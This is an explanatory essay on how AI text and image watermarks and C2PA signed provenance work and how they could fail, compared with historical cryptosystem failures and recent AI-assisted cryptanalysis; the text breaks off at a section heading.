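# Will AI watermarks and signed provenance fail through deployment practice or through theory?

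## How AI-made text, images and files are marked, and what counts as a failure

Companies that run generative AI systems now put machine-readable marks on much of what those systems produce, so that people can later check whether an AI made a given text, image or recording. One technique is the *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern added to the words or pixels during generation, which a matching program called the *detector* can find. The other is *signed provenance*, a digitally signed record of a file's origin and edits that travels with the file. Researchers have worked on both for years, but much of the deployment is recent, partly because the EU AI Act has required providers to mark generated content since 2 August 2026.

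Watermarks and signed provenance both rely on cryptography with secret keys. In deployed cryptography, the mathematics has mostly held, and the trouble has come from people who reused keys, lost them or ran the system carelessly. AI marks may or may not follow the same pattern. This is hard to judge partly because "the watermark failed" can refer to events as different as a stolen key and a screenshot, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how each kind of mark works.

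### Text: choosing words with a secret

A language model generates text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 or more, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…". "Sugary" is very unlikely to come next, but "overcast" and "grey" are both plausible. A random number determines which one appears, and the choice makes no difference to the reader.

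To watermark text, the software replaces the arbitrary random number it uses to choose each token with one it computes from a secret, the *watermark key*, and the few tokens just written. Anyone who holds the key can later recompute the number for each position and check whether the words tend to match the choices those numbers would have favored. The check needs no access to the model, the prompt or any log of the conversation.

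*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposes a two-list scheme, the easiest to work through by hand. Before each token, the software hashes the previous token, turning it into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. That number seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a "green" list of favoured tokens and a "red" list of the rest. If the hash also includes a secret key, outsiders cannot reproduce the lists. In the crudest version, the model may use only green tokens, which ruins some text because "Barack" calls for "Obama" and "Obama" is red half the time.

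So the practical version only tilts the odds, by adding a constant, δ, to the raw score of every green token before the scores become probabilities. If δ is 2, and "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely but only one is green, the model picks the green word about 88% of the time. If one word has a 99% probability and its single rival has 1%, the model still picks the likely word about 93% of the time, even when that word is red and the rival is green. The watermark is therefore stronger where the model has several plausible choices and weaker where one word is nearly certain. This openness of choice is called *entropy*, and low entropy is a persistent problem for every text watermark.

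To test a passage, the detector rebuilds the two lists at every position and counts the green tokens. A writer who knows nothing of the lists hits green about as often as the green share of the vocabulary, so the question is how far the count exceeds chance. The usual measure is the z-score, the excess in units of the standard deviation:

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Here *G* is the number of green tokens, *T* the total number of tokens, and γ the green share of the vocabulary. If the lists are of equal size, an unmarked passage of 200 tokens will have 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the detector finds 128, the excess is 28 and z is about 4. Kirchenbauer and colleagues put the *false positive rate* at that threshold, the share of unmarked text that the detector would wrongly report as marked, at 3 in 100,000.

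A passage with 26 green tokens out of 40 has a slightly higher proportion than before (65% against 64%), but its z-score is only about 1.9, and a fair coin gives 26 or more heads in 40 tosses about 4% of the time. That is too weak a basis for accusing a student. For a fixed proportion of green tokens, the z-score grows with the square root of the length, so a passage four times as long gives twice the score. This is why every provider warns about short passages. Better engineering of the detector would not remove the problem, because it comes from counting a small number of tokens.

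The original experiment used OPT-1.3B, a small open model. With δ at 2, marked passages of 200 tokens averaged 159.5 green tokens, and 98.4% of them scored above the threshold of 4. The misses were mostly low-entropy passages, typically text the model had memorised. This score is still the standard, and *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (November 2026) uses it unchanged.

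The largest deployments use a different method, without lists. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes this method, the text version of SynthID, Google DeepMind's family of watermarks. The software hashes the key with the last four tokens to give each candidate token a row of pseudorandom 0s and 1s, one for each round of a knockout tournament. The entrants are drawn using the model's own probabilities, so a likely token may enter many times. In each round, entrants compete in pairs, the higher digit wins, and a coin toss breaks ties. The final winner becomes the next token. The detector averages the digits of the tokens in a text. Unmarked text averages about one half, and marked text scores higher.

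Suppose a one-round tournament draws two words, and "overcast" and "grey" each have a 50% chance on each draw. Half the time, the pair is mixed. If "overcast" holds a 1 and "grey" a 0, "overcast" wins every mixed pair and is chosen 75% of the time. After different preceding words, the digits may be reversed and favour "grey". Averaged over all seeds, each word is still chosen exactly 50% of the time, but the average digit of the chosen word rises from 0.5 to 0.625, which the detector measures. The two-list scheme does not preserve the model's probabilities in this way. Averaged over random lists, the 1% rival in the earlier example would appear about 2.3% of the time, so rare words become more common than the model's probabilities imply. If the model is certain of the next word, both draws produce the same token and the tournament leaves no detectable signal.

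Dathathri and colleagues generally ran 30 rounds, and they tested the balanced setting on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses without finding a loss of quality. Anthropic's statement that its mark has no practical effect on Claude's answers rests partly on that experiment. The experiment is good evidence for the average answer, but it is less relevant to whether the mark can be detected, which depends on the text. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to vary less in their choice of next word, which leaves less room for any mark.

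*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for its current text watermark, textGrain. The detector found the mark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and in about 95% at 400 tokens. It did substantially worse on mathematics. These rates assume a false positive rate of 1%, which is hundreds of times looser than the threshold in the 2023 experiment. The two results come from different schemes and texts, so the comparison is rough, but a looser test that misses one unaltered passage in five suggests that the early laboratory results overstated how well the technique works. At a 1% false positive rate, a university that ran 300 honest essays of that kind through such a detector should also expect about three false reports.

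The keyed schemes described so far use the same secret to mark text and to detect the mark, so anyone who can run the full detector on their own machine has what they need to write text that passes. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, by Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, showed that a provider can instead embed a cryptographic signature in the word choices, so that anyone can check the mark but only the provider can make it. Google and Anthropic did not choose this method for text, so their detectors stay behind a service.

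### Images, sound and video: two trained networks

A picture has no next word to choose, and Google's image watermark goes on after the picture is finished. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, described a pair of neural networks. The first, the encoder, takes a finished image and changes many pixels by amounts too small to see. The second, the decoder, takes any image and returns a score for whether those changes are there. Google trains the two together, so neither the pattern nor the way of reading it comes from a rule that an engineer wrote down. In simplified form, training looks for an encoder *f* and a decoder *g* that solve

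$$\min_{f,g}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))),+1)+\ell(g(\tau(x)),-1)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,f(x))\le\epsilon$$

Training takes an image *x*, marks it or leaves it alone, and applies an everyday change τ, such as compression, cropping or a colour filter. The penalty ℓ is high whenever the decoder gives the wrong answer, and the constraint keeps the marked image within a small visual distance ε of the original. Because the training includes everyday changes, the decoder learns to find the pattern after them. A larger ε would make the mark sturdier but easier to see, and most of the engineering goes into balancing the two. Google's developers compared marked and original images side by side, and wanted their own guesses about which was which to be right only about 50% of the time.

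After training, the engineers set a threshold for the decoder's score by measuring scores on large collections of marked and unmarked images, aiming for false positive rates far below 1%. The system can also carry a *payload*, a short hidden message that distinguishes one model or customer from another. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the payload in the version for outside partners is 136 bits in an image of 512 by 512 pixels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, that version detected 99.72% of marked images after the worst of the everyday changes in Google's tests, against 83.37% for the next best method. Gowal and colleagues treat deliberate attacks as a separate problem. They hold that perfect security is impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive.

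The encoder works on any image, including a genuine photograph, so anyone who has it can forge the watermark. If something leaks, there is no short key to change, because the secret is the pair of networks. Google can keep improving the decoder, but the encoder has to stay fixed within a version so that the decoder can still read the watermarks in the billions of images already in circulation. Audio and video watermarks work in much the same way, with the pattern in the frequencies of the sound and the frames of the video.

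### Files: a signed record

Signed provenance attaches a statement to a file without changing the content. The main standard comes from an industry body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and users see it as Content Credentials. The statement lists assertions such as which tool made the file, when, and what edits followed. It relies on five ordinary cryptographic components.

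A *hash* is a short number that a program computes from a file's bytes. Changing one pixel produces an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same one. The record includes the hash, which ties the record to that file alone. A *signature* is a number that the maker computes from the record with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but that key can't be used to sign. With the text watermarks above, checking requires the same secret as marking.

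A public key doesn't identify its owner, so an issuer called a certificate authority supplies a *certificate*, a signed statement that the key belongs to a given maker or device. Anybody could become an issuer, so C2PA keeps a *trust list* of the issuers that every checking program must accept. If a key leaks, the issuer can declare the certificate invalid before it expires, which is called *revocation*. Trusted time-stamps show when each signature was made, so the issuer can invalidate signatures made after a theft without affecting earlier ones.

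To check a signed image, a program recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the record, verifies the signature, and follows the certificate back to an issuer on the trust list. If every check passes, the user knows that whoever controlled a particular key signed this exact file and record, that neither has changed since, and that an accepted issuer vouched for the key.

A valid C2PA signature does not prove that the signed record is true. C2PA's security notes give the example of someone photographing a high-definition television. The camera correctly signs what came through the lens, every check passes, and a viewer takes a studio production for a real event. Since version 2.0 of the standard, the core signature has belonged to the software or device that made the record, not to a person or organisation. According to the same notes, C2PA does not protect against someone removing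 the record altogether, and its threat model assumes that attackers do not already have the signing keys, though they may try to get them.

Images routinely lose their C2PA record, often without anyone intending to remove it. OpenAI says uploading, downloading, changing the file format, resizing and taking a screenshot can all remove it. For that reason, it began adding SynthID watermarks to images alongside C2PA in May 2026. The two work well together because the C2PA record holds a lot of information but is easily lost, while the watermark holds very little but stays in the image.

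### Who marks what in December 2026

Anthropic marks the most text by default. In August 2026 it committed to watermarking all text from Claude models launched on or after 2 August. The commitment applies worldwide because, Anthropic said, it had no durable way to limit the mark to one region. It has since added earlier models. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, including the versions that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell through their clouds. On six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes certain sampling settings. Claude also attaches C2PA records to the image files it makes. Anyone can check these files with a free tool, but the text detector is in private preview for bodies such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers.

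PPC Land wrote that Anthropic embedded its own text watermark rather than adopting SynthID, while Anthropic describes the mark as a version of the SynthID text method. The accounts are compatible if one separates the method from the key. Anthropic uses Google's published technique with its own secret key, so Google's detector cannot read Claude's mark and Anthropic's cannot read Gemini's.

OpenAI has moved more cautiously on text. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October 2026, announced a phased rollout. As Rijo describes it, eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU was to get the textGrain mark over the following weeks, with no change by default elsewhere. Customers using OpenAI's programming interface can turn it on for selected models in any country. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the text detector. Supported images from ChatGPT,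 Codex and the programming interface carry both a C2PA record and a SynthID watermark, and the tools for checking OpenAI's images and audio are public.

Google was marking Gemini's text by 2024 and marks all of its AI-generated imagery. By 19 May 2026 it counted more than 100 billion marked images and videos, plus 60,000 years of audio. In October it opened its detector to everyone through a website, which Kohli (2026) announced on the 7th in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. The site accepts images, video and audio, but it recognises only marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*. The site's terms ban bulk checking by software. A result of "not detected" may simply mean that another company's model made the file.

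Google says that people make a million verification requests a day across its services. The October launch material gives no accuracy rates. If the public detector had the 0.1% false positive rate of the published tests, a million daily checks of unmarked files would produce about a thousand false positives. Google says only that false alarms are very rare, so the true figure may be far lower.

Signed records are more widely used than any single watermark. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, lists Meta and OpenAI among the companies that attach C2PA records to generated media, and makers of cameras and photo-editing software use the same standard.

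All of these marks are evidence that AI was involved, which is weaker than evidence of authorship. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised the case of communications staff who use Claude to tidy or translate a press release that a person drafted, and so add an AI signature to it. The worry is probably overdone for light proofreading, because only the few words Claude changed can carry the mark, but it is justified for translation, where Claude chooses every word.

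### What counts as a failure

Suppose a mark that ought to be there is missing, or one turns up where it has no business. Two questions sort the event.

The first question is whether the scheme ever claimed to withstand or cover what happened. If it did not, the event is an *out-of-scope loss*. For example, a screenshot of a picture with Content Credentials has no provenance record, and C2PA never promised that it would. The photographed television is also an out-of-scope loss, even though no record is missing, because the signature was never meant to certify the scene.

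If the scheme did claim to cover the case, the second question is whether the mark would still have failed if everyone had followed the specification. If not, it is a *practice failure*. Suppose an engineer at a software company leaves the private signing key in a public code repository, and a stranger uses it to sign a fabricated photograph. The fake passes every check until somebody notices and the issuer revokes the certificate. The hash and the signature worked correctly, but the company broke the specification's requirement to keep the key secret.

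A *design failure* can happen even when nobody leaks a key or skips a step. The two-list scheme has a small one, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues pointed out. The list depends only on the previous token, so the second word of a repeated pair always gets the same colour. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human author adds a green token each time they write the name. When one such pair supplies a share *r* of the tokens in an otherwise ordinary text of T tokens, the expected z-score is about r√T. At 5% of a 6,400-token document, the expected score is 4, which is high enough to report a person's own work as machine-made.

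The remedy is to count each pair once. Once the specification includes that rule, the same false report can come only from an operator who left it out, so a design failure has become a practice failure. The test therefore depends heavily on the text of the specification. Much of the history of security engineering consists of changes like this, so the proportion of practice failures in any field partly reflects how long people have been rewriting its specifications. People have had decades to do this for cryptographic signatures and about two years for text watermarks at commercial scale.

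Some failures are hard to classify as design or practice. A company can reduce its design failures by promising less, and it is hard to tell whether a goal like the one for SynthID's image mark, to make key attacks as difficult and expensive as possible, has been met. The sensible reading is that an attack on a correctly run system counts as a design failure if it takes few resources but not if it takes very many, though people will disagree about the threshold. Leaking a shared watermark key is a practice failure, but the designers chose a scheme in which every organisation that runs the full detector must hold the secret, and each extra holder adds another place it could leak. Signed provenance avoids that problem because checking a file takes only public keys.

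Outsiders cannot yet apply the test to textGrain with much confidence, because without a full specification they cannot say whether a given failure departed from it. When OpenAI announced the scheme, it promised an open-source release and further detail in its technical report.

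## How real cryptosystems were broken in practice

The security of British banks in the 1980s was about as hard for outsiders to judge as that of an unpublished watermark is now. When customers complained about "phantom withdrawals", cash-machine debits they knew nothing about, banks told them they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them. In 1992 hundreds of these customers sued in the High Court in London, and their side hired Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, as an expert. Anderson interviewed former bank employees and criminals, read victims' statements and searched the literature, then published the findings in 1993 as *Why Cryptosystems Fail*.

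### Cash machines

The bank encrypted each account number with DES, then the standard cipher, under a secret PIN key, and four digits of the result became the customer's PIN. A thief with a stolen card and three guesses should have had less than a 1 in 3,000 chance of guessing the PIN. But anyone who got hold of the PIN key could forge a card for any account at the bank, so the industry focused on guarding that key against attackers with the skills of a government signals agency.

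In the later journal version of *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, Anderson counted only two skilled attacks among hundreds of documented failures. In one, a telephone engineer in Japan recorded card data and PINs from a phone line. In the other, technicians elsewhere reprogrammed a communications processor to approve every withdrawal at a machine where their accomplices were waiting. The main causes of phantom withdrawals were program bugs, cards stolen from the post, and theft by bank staff.

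Ordinary bugs were possibly the largest cause of wrong debits. The minister responsible for banking first put the error rate at 1 in 1.5 million transactions. Under pressure from the lawsuit, the estimate rose to 1 in 34,000, or about 30,000 wrong debits a year in Britain. Anderson's own guess was 1 in 10,000. He also estimated that a bank with 50,000 employees that issued cards and PINs through its branches could expect about two incidents of staff theft every business day.

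Some of the frauds exploited flaws in how banks used encryption, without breaking the encryption algorithm, DES. One large London bank wrote the encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip. Criminals found by trial and error that they could change the account number on their own card to somebody else's and still use their own PIN. To let machines check PINs offline, another bank gave every credit-card customer a PIN whose first and last digits had the same sum as the middle two. The machines accepted any of the 670 PINs, out of 10,000 possible, that fit this rule. In both cases the staff followed the specification, so these were design failures.

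Other cases were due to carelessness. One bank needed to create a shared key with the card company VISA but had no terminal that could connect to its security equipment, so a contractor lent it a laptop. The auditors and senior managers who gathered to create the key did not realise that the laptop could record everything that passed through it. The contractor kept a recording and later used it to decrypt the bank's PIN key, apparently for fun. Banks could buy equipment that kept such keys away from programmers, but of at least 1,000 American banks that processed their own transactions, only about 300 had bought it by late 1990.

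Anderson's list of explained frauds may undercount skilled thieves, who are less likely than clumsy ones to end up in it. He was also working for the plaintiffs, and the banks kept no central record of complaints. Even so, the undercount would have to be enormous for two cases in several hundred to become a large share. Anderson concluded that "the threat model was completely wrong" because designers had worked on what could possibly happen and neglected what was likely to happen.

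The banks' confidence also caused harm. In 1985 a court convicted a teenage girl in Ashton of stealing £40 from her father. She had pleaded guilty because her lawyers told her she had no defence, but it later turned out that the bank had made a clerical error and tried to cover it up.

### Secrets that somebody used twice

A one-time pad is a cipher with a proof that no amount of computing can break it. The sender adds a page of secret random digits to the message, the receiver subtracts the same digits, and both destroy the page. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that an eavesdropper learns nothing from the encrypted message except its length. The proof requires that the digits are random and secret, that there are enough of them to cover the whole message, and that nobody uses a page twice.

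Soviet diplomats, trade officials and spies used one-time pads during the Second World War. They turned words into groups of digits with a codebook, then added the pad digit by digit without carrying. In early 1942, the Soviet office that made the pads printed more than 35,000 pages in duplicate, probably to keep up with wartime demand, and sent the copies to different users.

Suppose one message contains the code group 3714, another contains 5092, and both clerks add the key 8625. The groups go out as 1339 and 3617. An eavesdropper who subtracts the second from the first, again without carrying, gets 8722, which is also what comes of subtracting 5092 from 3714. The key has dropped out:

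$$C_1 - C_2 = (P_1 + K) - (P_2 + K) = P_1 - P_2 \pmod{10}$$

Here *P* is a message, *K* the shared key and *C* what the eavesdropper intercepts. The difference still combines two messages, but real messages are repetitive, which helps an analyst separate them. If the analyst guesses that a common word appears at some point in one message, the difference gives the group at the same point in the other. A wrong guess usually produces an improbable group, while a right one produces a group that also appears elsewhere.

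American codebreakers worked on this traffic from 1943 to 1980, later under the name Venona. They also had to reconstruct the codebooks, and they read all or part of only about 3,000 messages out of hundreds of thousands. Their success rate closely tracked the use of duplicated pages. Of the Soviet intelligence messages between New York and Moscow, they read some part of 49% of those from 1944 but only 1.8% of those from 1942. That was enough to expose Klaus Fuchs, who had passed on atomic bomb secrets, and the British diplomat Donald Maclean. The clerks who encrypted the messages had followed their instructions and could not have noticed that another office held the same page.

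The one-time pad is an extreme case because it loses its guarantee the second time a key is used. Most modern ciphers let one key protect billions of messages, so reusing a key is a mistake only in schemes that forbid it.

The security of Enigma, the German cipher machine, depended on having too many possible daily settings to try, about 159 quintillion for the standard army version. Operators' habits reduced the number that codebreakers had to test. Operators had to choose three letters as the starting position for each message, and some chose a girlfriend's initials or neighbouring keys on the keyboard. Some barely moved the rotors after setting up the machine in the morning, so their first message revealed part of the day's setting. Many sent weather reports and "nothing to report" in the same words every day, which gave the codebreakers at Bletchley Park in England known text to work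 from.

Enigma was broken through design failures as well as operator mistakes. The machine could never encrypt a letter as itself, so an analyst could slide a guessed phrase along an intercepted message and reject any position where two letters matched. A 20-letter phrase would rule out more than half of the wrong positions. Until 1940, the German army also instructed operators to encrypt twice the three letters that set the machine's starting position for each message. In 1932 the Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski used this repetition, along with documents a German official had sold to the French, to work out the machine's wiring.

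Gordon Welchman, who ran the section that attacked German army and air force traffic, thought Enigma would have been unbreakable if the Germans had used it properly. The German navy offers a partial test, because it used a similar machine with a larger choice of rotors and much stricter procedures. Bletchley Park could not read the main naval traffic regularly until 1941, when the British captured key lists and codebooks at sea. Anderson wrote that poor handling of codebooks and cipher machines opened many wartime networks to codebreakers, and that the Germans solved British naval codes before the invasion of Norway with the same techniques the British had used against them in the First World War.

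Sony repeated something more modern. The PlayStation 3 checked a digital signature before it would run a program, and only Sony had the private key. The signing method, a widely used standard called ECDSA, calls for a new random number each time. Part of every signature is a number *s*, calculated as

$$s = k^{-1}(z + r\,d) \bmod n$$

where *d* is the private key and *k* is the random number. Anyone who has the signed program can find the other values. One signature therefore gives an outsider one equation with two unknowns, which is no help. If *k* is the same in a second signature, there are two equations with the same two unknowns, and anybody who remembers school algebra can solve them.

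In December 2010 a group called fail0verflow showed at a hackers' conference in Berlin that Sony had used the same *k* in every signature. Days later George Hotz published a key from deeper in the console's start-up process. Owners could then run programs Sony had not approved, including pirated games. Sony sued Hotz and members of the group in January 2011 and soon settled with Hotz. Sony changed its system software to stop relying on the exposed keys, but it could not replace what was fixed in the hardware of consoles already sold.

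*Security Pitfalls in Cryptography* (Schneier, 1998), a summary of years spent analysing commercial products, had already listed "reusing random parameters that should never be reused" among the faults that Schneier's firm often found. Sony's mathematics was good, but the company broke a rule that was in the standard, so this was clearly a failure of practice.

### Keys that were easy to guess

Schneier also put weak random-number generators high on the list, and in 2006 a maintainer of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, accidentally created one. A program that looks for memory errors had flagged two lines in OpenSSL, the library that made most of Debian's keys, and the maintainer disabled both. One of them fed randomness into the generator. Without it, only the number the operating system gives each running program, which went up to 32,768, varied from one run to the next.

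Breaking an ordinary 2,048-bit RSA key should take about 2¹¹² operations. The Debian keys looked just as long and passed every format check, but there were only about 2¹⁵ possible keys for each type and size on a given kind of computer, and researchers soon published complete lists. The flaw lasted until May 2008 and also affected Ubuntu, which builds on Debian. One update fixed the software, but replacing the keys took much longer because administrators had to find every key made in the previous twenty months and every server that trusted it. Anyone who had used a sound key of the older DSA type on an affected machine had to replace it too, because DSA, like the PlayStation's method, needs a secret random number for each signature.

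Four years later Nadia Heninger, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues scanned the whole public internet for *Mining Your Ps and Qs* (2012) and found that about half a percent of the servers running SSH, a protocol for remote log-in, still used Debian's weak keys. They also found a subtler fault, in which different devices had RSA keys that shared a prime. An RSA public key is the product of two large secret primes, and it is secure only if those primes are hard to recover. If two keys share a prime, Euclid's algorithm can find it without factoring either key, just as it finds that 77 and 91 share the factor 7, and it is fast even for numbers hundreds of digits long.

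The team computed the private keys of 0.50% of hosts running TLS, the protocol that protects websites, and 0.03% of SSH hosts in this way. They also obtained the DSA keys of another 1.03% of SSH hosts, because those hosts had repeated the randomness in their signatures. Another 5.23% of TLS hosts still used the manufacturer's default key. Most of the affected devices were routers, firewalls and similar boxes, which generate their keys when first switched on, before they have collected any unpredictable data.

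These percentages are small, but the scan covered more than 10 million hosts for each protocol, so half a percent is tens of thousands of machines. The owners could not have found the fault by looking at their own key, because it appears only when someone compares many keys. Users of the Venona pads could not have found the fault from their own pads either.

### An issuer that lost control

Attackers sometimes take a signing key, as they did from Microsoft and from makers of disc players, or extract it from a product, as researchers did with early cameras that signed their photographs. In the summer of 2011, an intruder got into the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and had its systems issue at least 531 false certificates without needing to take a key. One of the certificates covered every Google address. Browsers accepted certificates from DigiNotar, so they would accept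 a false site with that certificate as Google.

Each certificate passed every check because DigiNotar's genuine key had signed it. Someone then used the Google certificate to intercept traffic in Iran, and about 300,000 internet addresses there connected through it. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, found that all the certificate servers were on one Windows network and that one weak administrator password gave access to all of them. The public servers ran outdated software, and the machines Fox-IT examined had no antivirus protection.

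DigiNotar noticed the break-in in July, revoked the false certificates it could find and told nobody, but it missed the one for Google. At the end of August an Iranian user reported a browser warning. Browser makers then removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted issuers, and the company was bankrupt within a month. Honest customers' certificates also stopped being trusted, including those of much of the Dutch government. C2PA's trust list for signed media has the same structure, so a program that stops trusting a careless issuer also stops trusting everything signed with that issuer's certificates.

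### How often each cause turns up

Famous cases make a poor sample because people retell the embarrassing ones. In *Why Does Cryptographic Software Fail?* (2014), David Lazar, Haogang Chen and colleagues instead examined 269 cryptographic vulnerabilities recorded in the main public database of software flaws between January 2011 and May 2014. Only 17% were in cryptographic libraries, the shared code that carries out encryption and signing. The other 83% were in programs that misused those libraries.

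*You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Jenny Blessing, Michael Specter and Daniel Weitzner, 2021) studied vulnerabilities in eight widely used cryptographic libraries, where one would expect to find mathematical flaws. Of the vulnerabilities, 37.2% were memory-safety errors, which are common in large C programs, and 27.2% were cryptographic. The cryptographic share includes implementation mistakes, such as code whose running time leaks information about the key, so the share caused by broken mathematics must be smaller.

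Both results support the same conclusion as Anderson's, and they don't depend on anyone's choice of anecdotes. But they count entries without weighing how much harm each one does. The Debian flaw was one entry, and so is an error in a program that almost nobody runs. A break in a standard algorithm may also be a single entry, even though it affects every product that relies on the algorithm. The counts are good evidence about where mistakes happen, but much weaker evidence about where the worst damage comes from.

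The line between mathematics and practice isn't always clear either. *Risks of Relying on Cryptography*, a column in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, argues that choosing a published algorithm and a long key doesn't guarantee security. It describes how analysts extracted keys from smart cards by measuring time, power use or radiation, and how a researcher broke messages signed with RSA in a common format without breaking RSA itself. When the columnist once told an employee of the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, that a certain attack was cheating, the employee looked bewildered. An algorithm's security proof or track record covers only the kinds of access that its designers considered.

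### When the mathematics did fail

Hash functions are the clearest examples. Finding two files with the same hash under MD5, a function from 1991, should take around 2⁶⁴ attempts. In 2004 the cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published pairs of inputs with the same MD5 hash, and within a few years a laptop could find such pairs in seconds. In 2008 a team used this weakness and a cluster of 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to make a fake certificate authority that browsers would accept.

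In 2012, investigators found Flame, an espionage program, on computers in Iran and other Middle Eastern countries. It could spread by posing as a Windows update because its makers had used an MD5 collision to forge a certificate that appeared to come from Microsoft. The forgery was possible only because one Microsoft licensing service still signed certificates with MD5, eight years after Wang's result. The attack therefore required both a mathematical break in MD5 and an operator that had not stopped using it.

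SHA-1, MD5's successor, was broken with less known harm. Wang's group published a theoretical attack in 2005, and researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced the first actual collision in 2017, using about 6,500 years of processor time and 110 years of graphics-chip time. The twelve years between them gave ample warning. By 2017 the major browsers had stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates or were about to, and no one has documented a criminal use of a SHA-1 collision.

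SIDH, a method for two parties to agree on a secret key, was broken without warning. It had been public since 2011, and its designers expected it to resist attacks by quantum computers. NIST, the US standards agency, was still considering a version of it when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium published an attack in July 2022. Their program recovered a key at the lowest proposed security level in about an hour on one ordinary processor core. The attack used a 1997 theorem that specialists in this kind of cryptography had not thought to apply. Google and Cloudflare had run trials of the method, but no major user depended on it.

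A similar thing happened in July 2026 to HAWK, a candidate for NIST's next set of quantum-resistant signature standards, except that an AI model did much of the work. HAWK had already had two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page reports that a researcher there, working with Claude Mythos Preview, found an attack that halves the scheme's effective key size. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The estimates for the two larger versions also fell, but both remain impractical to attack (The Hacker News, 2026). *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026), by the writer of a newsletter on digital money, reports that the model worked for about 60 hours, that the computing cost about $100,000, and that HAWK's designers had confirmed the finding and withdrawn the scheme.

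SIDH and HAWK were broken while they were still candidates, and public contests exist to find such faults. The good record of the mathematics in deployed systems therefore comes partly from selection, since algorithms reach wide use only after rivals have spent years trying to break them. Algorithms that skipped that stage have a much worse record. Schneier wrote that secret, in-house algorithms were "invariably" very weak and could be reverse-engineered in only a couple of days. No AI watermark in commercial use has been through a public contest of this kind, so we can't assume that watermarks will fail mathematically as rarely as standard ciphers do.

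In the most recent break, in September 2026, a group of academics forged 1,024-bit RSA signatures without finding the private key. RSA is the oldest widely used signature method, and NIST's guidance has long ruled out new signatures with keys that short. The attack dates from 2007, as the blog Schneier on Security pointed out, and it worked only on signatures without padding, the fixed filler that nearly all real systems add. The forgery took 1,380 years of processor time, spread over five months.

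In November, AI agents at Google DeepMind repeated the computation on the same test key in just over three days, using 391 years of processor time. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account. The saving in processor time came mostly from better code and better organisation of the computation. The agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code and ran 336 distributed experiments without manual debugging. Factoring the key directly would have taken between 500,000 and a million years of processor time, so forging one signature now takes less than a thousandth of that.

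The access this attack requires is much harder to get than the computing power. The attacker needs a signing device that will sign about four billion pieces of data the attacker chooses, which would take 46 days of continuous requests at a thousand signatures a second. DeepMind used a software imitation of such a device. It newly found that padding gives no extra protection once the attacker controls about half of the block to be signed. A device that does its own hashing of the message isn't open to this attack. Where the attacker controls only a short hash of 32 bytes, DeepMind estimates that its method is about 1,600 times better than the previous one, but it has not run the method at a realistic size.

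WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026), an article on a Dutch news site, describes a second result, which applies to an attacker who wants to break many keys of the same length. The attacker does one large computation in advance and reuses it for every key, and the agents found a way to make each additional 1,024-bit key about 30 times cheaper to break. This result is also a calculation, and nobody has built the attack. Nadia Heninger, who led the 2012 scan, was one of the outside cryptographers on the project. Keys of 2,048 bits or more are unaffected, as *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports. An organisation whose signature was forged with these methods today would have been using a key length that the standards had retired, just as Microsoft was using MD5 after it had been retired.

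The 2026 results give some reason to doubt that the historical pattern will continue. WATTBA quotes Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science work, as saying that large steps in this field have usually taken years or decades, and that agents have now made several within months. Anderson's survey and the vulnerability counts come from a period when skilled cryptanalysis was scarce and expensive. If it becomes cheap, attackers who used to bypass the mathematics will have less reason to do so.

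So far that is a forecast. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack related to structured lattices, the mathematics under two of the new quantum-resistant standards. The company said that its models had not broken either standard, but that the result lowers long-term confidence in both (ABC News, *'Do not ignore this'*, 2026). The outside cryptographers who reviewed the attack found that it needs a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than earlier attacks that were already infeasible. Two days later, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that several AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, without saying which (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", and experts found no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as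 government encryption warnings spark confusion*, 2026). The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to the new standards, and did not change the lattice-based ones.

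## The view that marking schemes will fail in practice first

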